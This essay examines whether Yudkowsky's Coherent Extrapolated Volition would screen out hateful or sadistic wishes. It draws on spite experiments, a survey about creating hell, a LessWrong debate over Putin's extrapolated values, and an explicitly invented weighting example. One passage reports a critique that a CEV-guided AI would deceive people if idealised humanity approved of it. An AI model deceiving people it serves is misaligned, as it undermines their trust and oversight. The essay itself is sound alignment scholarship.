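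But the rule would not exclude an honest hater whom Ivo admires, because Ivo wouldn't object to having learned from him. It might also exclude good influences. A man may be kind today because his grandmother frightened him with invented stories about what happens to cruel boys. If he resents the deception, the AI might exclude her influence and, with it, some of his kindness.

The other obvious rule, to keep the influences that make people nicer, would be a moral filter. It is an obvious rule because Yudkowsky gives niceness as a reason for including social forces. But a designer who let Ivo hear only kind neighbours would indirectly be extrapolating compassion without hatred, which Yudkowsky refuses to do.

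Yudkowsky suggests testing a design by asking what advice you would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Such programmers might well think sermons against unbelievers are worth including in the extrapolation and mixed schools corrupt the young. He says that programmers who used their own definitions of wisdom and kindness to pick humanity's leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". Programmers who picked everyone's teachers and friends would be doing nearly the same thing.

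The 2004 text contains no instruction to select influences by niceness. If the AI followed only Yudkowsky's first reason, accuracy, it would include the school, the gathering and the television show in whatever proportions people would really meet them. That would be more neutral, but social forces might then make some people worse. Yudkowsky imagines a selfish majority that made sure everyone else "also grew into selfish bastards".

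### Whether more extrapolation drives people apart

A LessWrong post on coherence versus extrapolation, *CEV*, argues that people may move further apart the more the AI improves them. It imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare. Their beliefs have little bearing on whether they are polite to their neighbours, more on how they vote, and a great deal on what each would do with complete power over the universe, where one person's paradise may be hell for the others. CEV concerns the last of these, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". The post suggests first finding out what people agree on, then extrapolating.

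The usual answer is that people who grow up together will converge. The post addresses this answer and argues that the clause only hides the difficulty. Several readers disagreed. One said that social life easily makes people converge, but another replied that it makes their behaviour converge much faster than their values. A Marxist and a libertarian may get on well in the same office because neither can remake the world. With a superintelligence to carry out their wishes, they would lose that reason to compromise.

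Another reader thought that people would cooperate on a joint goal instead of trying to conquer one another, and pointed to a long historical trend towards cooperation. Someone replied that CEV is an algorithm, and won't continue a historical trend unless somebody designs it to. Another commenter mocked the hope, saying sarcastically that people who disagree with the commenter's ideology have obviously had bad childhoods or failed to learn the mathematics, and will get over it in the CEV. Anyone who expects hatred to vanish once people grow up together could be making the mistake this commenter was mocking.

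The best reply came from a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky, since another reader asked him whether this had always been the plan for CEV. He suggested that the AI should model how a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same concrete results as the AI does, rather than just telling him that God doesn't exist and modeling him screaming that this is wrong. Grand ideals would then count only as far as they would affect the fundamentalist's choices in particular, lived-in situations. The commenter admitted that he hadn't formulated this explicitly when he wrote the proposal, and that he was still unsure how to balance people's stated principles against their urges.

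The idea could help with some malice. A punisher who is comfortable with hell as a doctrine may be much less comfortable with a particular woman screaming in the next street for the ten-thousandth year. The results from Dallas also loosely support the idea, since the two parties moved closer while discussing specific policies. But it relies on the punisher finding actual suffering worse than the thought of it, and a sadist may prefer the actual suffering.

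Growing up together doesn't seem strong enough to answer the objection by itself. Yudkowsky's list of what might reduce disagreement includes better knowledge, better thinking, weaker unwanted impulses and leaving out decisions that people wouldn't want to count, but not growing up together. People can also converge on something cruel. Ivo's people and their neighbours might make peace by discovering that they both hate a third village upstream, and then agree that it should suffer.

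### Which hatreds company can soften

The clause helps people like Ivo most, whose hatred is partly a habit that has survived the false belief behind it. It can also help the reluctant hater, who wants to stop hating and will find that easier among people who want the same for him. In both cases, the benefit depends on the person growing up among good people.

Growing up farther together does much less for the sadist. Other people's disapproval may teach him to hide what he likes, just as players in the laboratory spite games did more damage when they could hide it. The AI looks at what he wants, so hiding the preference doesn't screen it out. A kinder childhood might have prevented his taste for cruelty, but "grown up farther" seems to mean adding years to the person he is now, not changing his childhood. Fifty years of friendship might still change him, though none of the experiments on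 contact or deliberation set out to study people who enjoy cruelty.

The punisher may become more certain of his doctrine among people who share it. If he lives among unbelievers, he may make friends whom he can't bear to see in hell, but he could then, like Mousa's footballers, make an exception for the people he knows without changing his view of other unbelievers.

Mixing groups can have other effects even when it reduces hatred. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* pooled 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups, and found that those with more contact with other groups tended to see less injustice and to give less support to policies that would repair it. The links were very weak and may have other explanations. But if contact does have this effect, an AI that put a wronged people among those who had wronged them might weaken a fair complaint along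 with the hatred.

Keeping them apart isn't neutral either, because it helps whoever wants the hatred to last. As with the order of the facts, the AI could try many versions, each with Ivo growing up among a different mix of people. His wish for clean water would appear in every version, but his wish to see the neighbours suffer would appear only in some, so the designer would again have to decide how much each version should count.

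## How much malice people would still endorse after reflection

The sadist and the punisher seem to keep their malicious wishes under all four clauses, so CEV's safety depends partly on how many people resemble them. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would require people who knew everything and had thought about it for years. Researchers can ask people what they want now and observe what they do when they can hurt a stranger unnoticed. Any estimate of what people would want after reflection is still a guess, including the many that habryka and his critics made in the spring of 2026.

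### A survey about creating hell

The most direct evidence about punishers comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay on what fanatical movements might do with very powerful AI. It reports an online survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, who rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One began "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" and said the purpose was to make all evil people suffer extremely and endlessly. Another was about whether the participant would personally create a system that inflicted unbearable pain on deserving people forever, and the third was about whether the world should have such a system.

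Two more questions tested whether people meant it. Participants chose how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to "Forever". They also used a slider to show what percentage of all people they thought deserved such pain forever. Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and gave a percentage of at least 1.

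Depending on the statement, about 10–14% of the Americans and 16–19% of the Chinese met all these conditions. For the statement about creating hell, the figure was 11–14% in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These percentages come from a sample of 1,084 participants, which excludes people who failed either of two attention checks, gave an impossible age or didn't report answering with complete honesty. An earlier question asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the sample also excludes anyone whose answers were inconsistent because their percentages for happiness and eternal pain totaled more than 110.

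Even after filtering, many participants contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, only 13% of participants passed the filters. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met every condition.

### Whether the answers were careless

In one table, a quarter of the Chinese participants thought that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. A reader suspected a mix-up, or that many participants had answered at random. A coauthor replied that the table included almost everyone, attentive or not, and that the 58% fell to 10% among people who passed the filters. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed were probably also less reliable than the Americans.

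The reader also passed on a suggestion to use response times to estimate who had been careless, but the researchers hadn't timed individual questions. They mainly argued, correctly, that someone clicking at random would rarely meet all the conditions. A random clicker has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that we should create hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and almost any point on the slider counts as 1% or more. The combined chance is about 4%, well below the results in any country.

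The researchers also found that the share of consistent endorsers hardly changed when they put back everyone they had filtered out. They took this as a sign that the result was robust, but it is a little odd, because if the excluded two-thirds had been clicking at random, putting them back should have cut the share roughly in half. Some of them may have been sincere people who failed a check. Others may have rushed through and picked whatever sounded harshest on evil people. The researchers suspect that hurried participants read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Participants who answered "boo" every time would look consistent even if they had never pictured anybody in pain.

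Online participants also differ from the general public. Among the Americans, 39% of those recruited through one service were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of those recruited through another.

The survey's main limitation is that it measures present attitudes. Participants didn't get new facts, a month to think or a chance to say whether they wished they felt differently. The results are not necessarily an upper limit on the malice people would endorse after reflection, because the third clause could remove the pity that now holds some punishers back.

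Two findings are still useful for judging CEV. Wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with a measure of sadism (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more strongly (0.37) with the view that society should always follow the participant's own core beliefs. Most of these people therefore look more like the punisher than the sadist. Most of the British and Chinese participants were also atheist or agnostic, so it seems people can want a hell without believing in God.

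### How common sadism and spite are

Estimates of how common sadism is depend on how researchers define it. According to the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, between 2% and 5% of people get sexual pleasure from inflicting pain, and about 7% of students in research samples report a milder everyday sadism. The true figures may be higher, because people don't like to admit to sadism.

But perhaps few of these people are sadists like the one in the test case, who needs a real, unwilling victim. The estimate for sexual sadism could include people who would stop at once if their partner were unwilling. Some researchers see everyday sadism in the popularity of violent films and video games, but anyone satisfied by a game doesn't need a real victim.

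Psychopathy rates are an even looser guide to malice, because many psychopaths may be dangerously indifferent to other people's suffering without wanting it. The review *Psychopathy and Sadism* puts psychopathy at 4.5% of adults, or about 1.2% on a stricter clinical checklist.

Experiments on spite are useful because they record what people do. In *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, about 10% of 172 participants paid to destroy an anonymous partner's money. Putting participants in a good or bad mood first made no significant difference. On average, they expected about 23% of partners to do this, so people may overestimate how spiteful others are.

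Other experiments have found more spite. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports rates of spite from 10% to 40% in earlier studies, but notes that few of them made spite costly or let participants be generous instead.

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave participants repeated chances to harm strangers at no cost to themselves and without the victims knowing. Most participants behaved consistently across rounds, and most did either no harm or as much as the experiment allowed. This suggests that spite may be concentrated in a minority who do as much harm as they can, although the harm was small and the study didn't test whether participants would make the same choices after years of reflection.

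Some people who seem to be punishing unfairness may be acting out of spite. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, studied people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Those who also punished players for breaking social norms towards others were generally kind and cooperative in other games. Those who rejected unfair offers but didn't punish on anyone else's behalf were more selfish.

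Like the campaigner against green shoes, a man of the second kind may give up his wish for revenge once he sees that he mostly resents being cheated. The punisher in the test case is of the first kind. He would want a stranger's torturer to suffer as much as his own, and he may otherwise be kind, so the AI can't count on better self-knowledge to change his mind.

### Fanatical punishers

*Retributivism* is the view that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself. Most people hold some version of it, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that they usually want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not endlessly. The essay describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They may think that everyone who disagrees with them deserves to suffer, and that no amount of suffering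 is enough.

Religious teaching might restrain some of them. The authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most believers to see the idea as blasphemy, because judgement belongs to God. A believer who understood his own religion better might therefore drop the plan and keep his faith. But some believers try to make prophecies come true. ISIS put unusual effort into the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying attributed to Muhammad places an apocalyptic battle there. A believer with a superintelligence might likewise build hell to make scripture come true.

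Secular fanatics could want much the same thing for traitors or counter-revolutionaries. Even gentle people have such fantasies. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* by imagining Hitler kept alive in unending pain, though he insists he would never want to act on this. That makes him a reluctant hater at most, but someone else could have the same fantasy and be proud of it.

The essay argues that extrapolation probably would not reform fanatics. Its example is a religious dictator in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his best interests might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

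That is a serious worry about an AI that serves the dictator as he is, but a weaker objection to CEV, which asks what he would want if he already knew the truth, however painful. The essay's better argument is that he may want to become more devout and less willing to doubt. The first clause would then correct his beliefs while the third made him cling to them, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

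Many people who aren't fanatics also resist evidence. The essay cites research by Pennycook and colleagues in which about 19% of participants leaned against taking account of evidence that contradicts their beliefs. It also reports that 30% of Americans would stick with their religion if science conflicted with it. But someone who trusts scripture over science usually does so because he thinks scripture is true, and he might want something different if he knew it was false. These figures are better evidence of how hard it would be to persuade living people than of what they would want if they knew the truth.

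### The argument over Putin

In April 2026, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* used Vladimir Putin to test how bad one person's extrapolated wishes could be. In it, habryka strongly preferred a future shaped by those wishes to one shaped by a random animal or a current AI system, or to no future worth having. He argued that rulers rise mainly through competence rather than cruelty, and that people tend to imagine their enemies as worse than they are. The participants who overestimated their partners' spite fit that second claim, though an economics experiment differs greatly from national politics.

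Critics replied that cruelty isn't always a way of keeping power. Some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, so a ruler with nothing left to fear might do more of it. According to a longer reply posted in May, most people would indeed turn out well, but a substantial minority would not. Several people gave numbers, all personal guesses.

| Who | Guess | What the guess is about |
|---|---|---|
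| habryka | Over 90% | Confidence that a taste for domination would not make Putin's extrapolated wishes disastrous |
| habryka | About 3% | Chance that Putin actively enjoys torture |
| Writer of the May reply | 5–50% | People who would still value others' suffering after gaining godlike power |
| A commenter on that reply | About 1% | People with more sadism than empathy when nothing threatens them |
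| The same commenter | About 10% | Chance that whoever won total power would have more sadism than empathy |
| Another commenter | Under 5% | People who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection |

The guesses are closer than they look because they concern different things. The person who put large-scale cruelty at under 5% could believe that 5–50% of people might take revenge on particular enemies but otherwise want a pleasant world, though he doubted the share was that high. Because CEV extrapolates everyone, the share of the whole population with such preferences matters more than the character of whoever is in charge.

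habryka was also asking whether the future would be good overall, which is a different question from whether malice would be screened out. He allows that someone who really hated a man called Bob might keep him on the old Earth and torture him forever while the rest of the universe flourished. He may be right that this beats an empty universe, but Bob's torturer would have kept his wish.

The two sides disagree about how common it is for people to endorse their own malice, how well that malice survives reflection, and how much harm one person would want. Evidence could settle one of these questions without settling the others.

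### How common it is

habryka thinks a lasting taste for torture is extremely rare, and that most reports of it in powerful people go back to propaganda. One critic answered from experience, describing acquaintances, some of whom had won scholarships for "leadership potential", who loved crushing other people's wills. Another pointed to criminals who extort children online into hurting themselves and who tell one another how much they enjoy it. habryka suspected that a closer look would turn up motives other than sadism, but he hadn't looked into the details. The critic said that both court cases and history contained plenty of evidence.

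Examples like these show that such people exist, but not how many there are or whether they need real victims. habryka thinks someone who wants rivals to humiliate might be satisfied with artificial ones that feel nothing.

Researchers could test this on a small scale. In a spite game, they could let a player choose between destroying a stranger's money and only watching it disappear on a screen while the stranger is still paid in full. A player who insisted on the real loss would be much closer to the sadist than one who would accept either. Researchers could also survey people about punishment, asking them to choose between a hell with real inmates and one that only appeared to have them.

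### How well it survives reflection

People who want to hurt others today may later give up that desire. habryka thought an obsessive need to hurt someone looked more like a malfunction than something a person would endorse after reflection.

The survey found that some people in mostly secular countries wish for hell, which gives some support to the critics who expected this wish to persist without belief in God. But it doesn't show whether believers who lose their faith keep the wish. Some of the atheists may also want hell as a deterrent, and they should stop wanting it once they learn that it deters nobody. Researchers could test both points by asking the same people about hell before and after they leave a religion, and asking those who still want it whether they would want it even if it prevented no crimes.

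Another suggestion was to have the consistent endorsers talk to an AI model that nudged them towards caring more about suffering. The experiment with antisemitic conspiracy theories used a similar method. But nudging people towards mercy shows only that their views can be changed. To find out what the "knew more" clause would do, researchers should limit the model to facts and check people's views again months later.

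habryka and the fanaticism essay also disagree about how fixed fanatics are. The essay describes the typical fanatic as almost incapable of changing his mind, and then counts hundreds of millions of people as fanatics, using support for ideological violence as its main test. habryka objected that practically none of them fit the description, and that most would mellow or change their beliefs if the people around them did. A reader replied that a movement can keep its members surrounded by believers for a very long time. If habryka is right, these hatreds depend heavily on company, and whether they survive will depend on whom the AI has people grow up with.

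Several critics thought that Putin wouldn't reflect at all. They thought he might make himself more intelligent and learn a great deal, but never question his values. habryka answered that a man who expected to live for centuries would have to work hard to stay the same. Their objection matters less for CEV, where the AI does the extrapolating, unless Putin asked for his values to be left alone and the AI respected that.

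The history of rulers is a rough test of how people act when they feel safe. One commenter thought that about half of the hereditary rulers who lived without much pressure had ruled fairly well, while the rest had mostly served the nobles around them and ignored everyone else. Another pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them. A proper study would compare many rulers before and after their rivals were gone, but it couldn't show how people act when they feel completely safe, because even the most secure dictators have had to worry about being poisoned.

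### How much harm one person would want

habryka's main reason for optimism was that hatred of particular people is limited in scale. A man might torture Bob, or even thousands of enemies, but to create trillions of copies of Bob he would need some unusual philosophical views about why copies matter.

A critic thought this made hatred sound far too intellectual. In the critic's view, someone obsessed with Bob doesn't need a theory of personal identity to want more Bobs. If Bob is already in the worst pain possible and the hater is still furious, making more Bobs is the only thing left that feels like hurting him more. Others argued that people who love cruelty would want to explore it endlessly, as other people explore art. habryka accepted that a taste for torture would be a harder case than hatred of individuals, but relied on it being rare.

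Even if few people would still endorse malice after reflection, a single person with an unlimited wish could want more victims than millions of others combined. If 1% of the world's 8 billion people each wanted a different enemy to suffer, there would be 80 million victims. One person who wanted a trillion copies of Bob to suffer would be asking for 12,500 times as many.

The survey suggests that even ordinary punishers may want more punishment than habryka allows for. Everyone counted as consistent had said that at least 1% of people, or at least 80 million, deserve unbearable pain forever. A quarter of all participants who passed the filters said 7% or more. They may not have worked out what those percentages mean, and some might be shocked if they did. A follow-up could tell them the number of people and ask again, which would help show how much of the wish comes from not thinking it through.

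A punisher wants the guilty to suffer, so unlike a sadist, he has no reason to create new people just to hurt them. But the number of people he considers guilty can grow. The fanaticism essay describes *purity spirals*, in which members of a movement compete to be the most severe and keep widening their definition of the enemy. Researchers could test which kind of wish people have by asking what they would do once everyone they thought guilty was in hell. They could also run spite experiments that raise the maximum harm step by step, to see whether the players who always choose the maximum ever stop.

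Some of the disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle it. One critic would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person suffers for as long as physically possible. Another gave similar weight to eternal torture. In response, habryka compared such a world to a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, which most people would accept. The second critic replied that endless torture may be worse than the same amount of pain in scattered moments, and that good things for some people may not make up for what happens to others.

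CEV may not bring about the harm one person wants, because it combines his wishes with everyone else's. A few malicious people could lose every time if it combines wishes by voting, or dominate the outcome if it uses bargaining.

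## How distance, spread and muddle weigh hateful wishes

After applying the four clauses to Ivo, the AI has many versions of what he wants. Today he wants his neighbours to suffer. After a month's thought he might only want them to leave, and after fifty years among them he might want them as friends. The AI has to decide how much each wish counts, and Yudkowsky proposes weighing them by distance, spread and muddle.

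### What the three quantities measure

*Spread* is how unpredictable a wish is. If the AI can predict whether you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana has no spread. A 30% chance that you will want one is an example of spread. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations too hard to carry out. Learning more about Ivo could fill in missing facts, but if his feelings in fifty years depend on whom he happens to meet next spring, the AI may never be able to predict them.

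*Muddle* is how far a wish contradicts itself or the person's other wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, you wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but you would complain if you didn't. Someone who hates his neighbours is muddled in the same way if he would feel cheated when they escaped punishment but ashamed when he saw them suffer.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps that led to it were. Yudkowsky gives rough grades of distance, and the last column applies them to Ivo.

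| Grade | Meaning | What Ivo might want |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | The person's actual decision | To hurt the neighbours |
| Short | The person would readily agree once someone explained it | To spare a family that arrived after the wells went bad |
| Medium | The person would need long education and argument, but would then find it obvious | To leave all the neighbours in peace |
| Long | The person can't understand it at all | Something that depends on ideas nobody in the valley has |

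Ivo might be furious to hear that he will one day want peace, but that doesn't make the distance long, because he understands what peace is. A firm conclusion can also be hard to explain. The chemistry that clears the neighbours is very firm, but a man who has never heard of arsenic might need months to follow it. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to combine firmness with ease of explanation.

Distance, spread and muddle do not depend on what the person wants. A wish to torture someone can be as clear, predictable and easy to explain as a wish for a banana. *Position* makes a similar complaint about CEV as a whole, pointing out that the AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. Weighing wishes by these three measures would not prevent this if the approval was clear and predictable.

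### Conflicted and settled haters

Muddle reduces the weight of a hateful wish when the person who holds it is conflicted about it. Suppose Ivo half disapproves of his wish to hurt the neighbours, while his cousin Marek hates them just as strongly and has never doubted his hatred. Ivo's wish counts for less than Marek's, although the neighbours would suffer equally from either.

Decent wishes lose weight in the same way when people are ashamed of them. Huckleberry Finn's wish to help Jim is muddled because he believes he ought to turn Jim in. A slave-catcher with a clear conscience has no such conflict, so his wish to catch Jim keeps its full weight.

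The clause about being the people we wish we were can make this worse. Someone who wants endless punishment but shudders at the thought of hell, and wishes he didn't, has a muddled wish today. If the AI extrapolates him as the person he wants to be, he no longer shudders, and his wish for endless punishment becomes clearer.

Arbital no longer uses the word "muddle" and suggests resolving conflicts between preferences instead of discounting them. In its example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also explain that their preferences are circular and ask again, or let them choose their own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

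Hateful preferences can be circular too. Ivo might prefer expelling the neighbours to beating them, because beating seems brutal. He might prefer peace to expelling them, because his daughter wants to marry Sela's son. Yet he might prefer beating them to peace, because peace would leave them unpunished. The methods that work for pizza could give different answers here, and measuring which outcome he would enjoy most could easily favour the beating. Letting him choose for himself would not help either, because the neighbours would bear the consequences. Resolving the conflict could leave Ivo sure that he wants to beat them, whereas a discount for muddle would at least weaken that wish.

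### Waiting to see whether the hatred lasts

When people's future decisions are hard to predict, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait. If Ivo makes peace in half of his modelled lives and goes on hating in the other half, the AI shouldn't hurt the neighbours for him now. Killing them would rule out making peace, which he may later want.

Waiting is good for the neighbours if they are safe in the meantime, but much worse for someone already locked in a hater's cellar. The AI could free the prisoner because it would be impossible to do so after the prisoner died. But the hater could use the same reasoning to oppose the release, since it would prevent later punishment, so the designer has to decide whose options matter.

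The wait could also be very long. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) pointed out that any prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities. He doubted that a single volition would fit the whole range, however powerful the AI was. Yudkowsky answers that the AI needs only a solution that is good enough across the range, not the best one, and he thinks of it as giving civilisation emergency first aid. Cleaning Ivo's water would be good enough in every version of his life. Deciding what should happen to the neighbours is harder, because some versions of Ivo want opposite things.

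Some spread may be impossible to remove ethically. A model of Ivo detailed enough to predict him reliably might itself be conscious, and Yudkowsky accepts that avoiding this could limit how accurately the AI predicts individuals. A faithful model of what a sadist does next might also contain a conscious victim.

Too much spread and muddle should make the AI stop altogether. This is a sensible precaution, but Marek's hatred is neither unpredictable nor confused, so it would not make the AI stop.

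### Why distance can favour present hatred

Ivo's present hatred is at the starting point of the extrapolation, so distance doesn't reduce its weight. His later wish for peace loses weight because he would need years to understand it. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating people's wish to be better may add considerable distance. The clause that offers the most hope of removing hatred may therefore produce the wishes that the AI discounts most.

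Distance is still useful because it makes it harder for an AI to attribute wishes to people that they wouldn't recognize as their own. Yudkowsky thinks a friend shouldn't extrapolate you beyond the point where you would readily agree, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested.

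Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further than a friend, since it could predict people much better and needs different precautions. He also thinks a genie would not help Fred if it warned him that his wish was dangerous but granted it when he told it to stop arguing. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. So a person's present whim counts for something, but if his future self would predictably be horrified, the horror "may win out, despite the added distance."

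That "may" leaves the outcome uncertain, and distance depends partly on custom. If people routinely edited their own minds, Fred's later horror at his plan to kill Steve would probably count as short-distance, and Steve would be safer even though neither man had changed.

Yudkowsky expects people's decisions to match their volitions as they become wiser, and their direct votes could then replace the AI's estimates. A sadist whose decisions already match his reflective wishes partly meets this condition. If he is also well informed and intelligent, a designer could deny him a direct vote only on the grounds that he isn't wise.

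### Why a "no" counts for more than a "yes"

Yudkowsky wants distance, spread and muddle to weaken "do this" faster than "don't do that". He imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. This would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they already have, so a "don't" can require the AI to intervene.

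He also thinks it should take less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to steer people into one. This generally works against malice, because a malicious wish tends to be specific. Ruling out futures in which Ivo's neighbours are tortured leaves almost every other future available, so a later Ivo should need less agreement to do that than the present Ivo would need to have them tortured.

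But a "no" can be hateful too. Ivo could object to anyone giving the neighbours clean water, and the punisher could object to anyone letting sinners out of hell. If our distant selves placed a huge value on a prison camp instead of cheesecake, then by the same reasoning the AI would protect the camp from people trying to tear it down.

Much also depends on how the designer describes a wish. A hateful wish can be put as a "yes", such as "keep the prisoner in pain", or as a "no", such as "don't let the doctor in". A hater could bring about exactly the future he wants through a series of small refusals, blocking the doctor, then the lawyer, then the prisoner's family. The designer could prevent this by judging the refusals as a group, since together they leave the prisoner with only one future. But somebody would have to decide which refusals to group.

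Hibbard saw a resemblance to his own proposal, in which an AI adds up everyone's happiness and gives unhappiness extra weight. Under his rule, however, the misery of Ivo's neighbours counts automatically, while within Ivo's volition it counts only if some version of Ivo objects to it.

### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the formula and numbers here are invented to illustrate how his rules might work. Suppose each wish has a "push":

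*push = strength × (1 − muddle) × (1 − spread) × r^distance*

Muddle and spread run from 0 to 1. Distance is 0 at ground zero, 1 for short, 2 for medium and 3 for long. With each step of distance, a wish keeps a share *r* of its weight, where *r* is 0.5 for a "yes" and 0.9 for a "no". For simplicity, only distance affects the two differently here, although Yudkowsky wanted spread and muddle to do so as well.

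| Wish | Strength | Muddle | Spread | Distance | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo now: hurt the neighbours | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Ivo later: don't hurt them | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Ivo later: share a waterworks with them | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Marek, now and later: hurt the neighbours | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.2 |

Ivo's present hatred has a push of 8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 3.6, with no reduction for distance. His later self's wish starts at 6 × 0.8, or 4.8. If that wish is a "no", it keeps 90% of its strength at each of two steps and ends at 3.9, just enough to stop him hurting the neighbours. If it is a "yes", it keeps half at each step and ends at 1.2. If the present Ivo objects to sharing a waterworks as strongly as he wants to hurt the neighbours, his objection wins by 3.6 to 1.2 and they don't get the waterworks.

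Marek's hatred has twice the push of Ivo's because he has no doubts about it. His later selves agree with him, so nothing in his volition opposes the harm. Even if he had a later self exactly like Ivo's, his hatred would outweigh that self's objection by 7.2 to 3.9.

Small changes in the numbers would reverse Ivo's result. If his muddle were 0.4 instead of 0.5, his hatred would have a push of 4.3 and outweigh his later objection. The two are equal at a muddle of 0.46, and it is hard to imagine anyone measuring self-contradiction that precisely. Lowering *r* for a "no" from 0.9 to 0.85 would also make the hatred outweigh the objection, by 3.6 to 3.5.

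A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote defends CEV against some philosophical objections by noting that it is meant to estimate what people value, not to define it, so it only needs to be reasonably accurate. That reply is fair when a small error makes the result slightly worse, but here a small error determines whether the neighbours get hurt. A designer could require a "yes" to outweigh any "no" by a wide margin. This would make Ivo's neighbours safer, but it wouldn't help with Marek, because his volition contains no "no".

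### How far to extrapolate

The AI can find Ivo's later objection only if it extrapolates him far enough. If it extrapolates only a short distance, it finds a man who would spare one newly arrived family and hurt the rest. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. An AI that stayed close to their existing values might have done so. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate far enough to find out which of today's ordinary practices people will later regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery.

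The further the AI extrapolates, the harder it becomes to check the result. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of complex patterns of light, and it insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or become an alien. He concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate an idealised self, and have to create themselves now.

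Horror at the AI's forecast wouldn't prove that the outcome was bad. Yudkowsky suggests that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he is sure that something about humanity's distant future would horrify people today even if it went well. Someone who saw cruelty in the forecast would have to decide whether it was real cruelty or something they couldn't yet appreciate. Most people would rightly trust their horror at a torture chamber, but the abolitionists would also have trusted their horror at interracial marriage.

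There is also no obvious point at which to stop extrapolating. The post by crazy88 discusses the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a person's idealised self would give different advice at different times. Picking one moment, such as step 387, seems arbitrary. The post suggests modelling many versions of the person, from various starting points along different paths, and having them vote and bargain. But it warns that if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". Similarly, if Ivo stays on his own side of the river in most of his possible lives, most of his representatives will hate the neighbours.

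A commenter on the post, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that the 2004 essay had already proposed looking at a range of possible selves. He also wanted to judge his future selves' cravings by his current values. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, he said, but that was no reason to give him any. This approach would guard against cruelty in someone who is kind today but would enjoy it if he tried it, though not in a sadist, whose current values already favor it.

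A reader of *CEV*, the LessWrong post on coherence and extrapolation, proposed another way to deal with heroin cravings. The AI could discount a craving if the person's past self would have wanted it gone and the person would be glad to have lost it. Ivo's hatred of his neighbours might meet both conditions if he was friends with them as a boy and would be relieved to stop hating them. But someone raised to be cruel from infancy may have no earlier self who would have objected.

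Yudkowsky suggests that the AI extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes fit together and don't conflict with vetoes from their long-distance selves. If that failed even with a second order of evaluation, the AI would give up. He thinks that even al-Qaeda programmers would advise an outsider to go to medium distance, because they would expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then. Both he and they would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to go further. He could accept handing the world to volitions that nobody today understands, but he would want a reason that people could understand.

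This rule is more neutral than continuing until the hatred disappears, which would let the designer choose the answer. But for the same reason, it could stop at a point where people agree on something cruel.

### The rules Yudkowsky moved out

Yudkowsky considered distance, spread and muddle ad hoc. He soon made the rules on coherence and influence optional extras, including the rule that gives a "no" an advantage over a "yes". He thought such extras were complicated, based on guesses and hard to remove, and that a good initial dynamic should be able to derive them itself. He also wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

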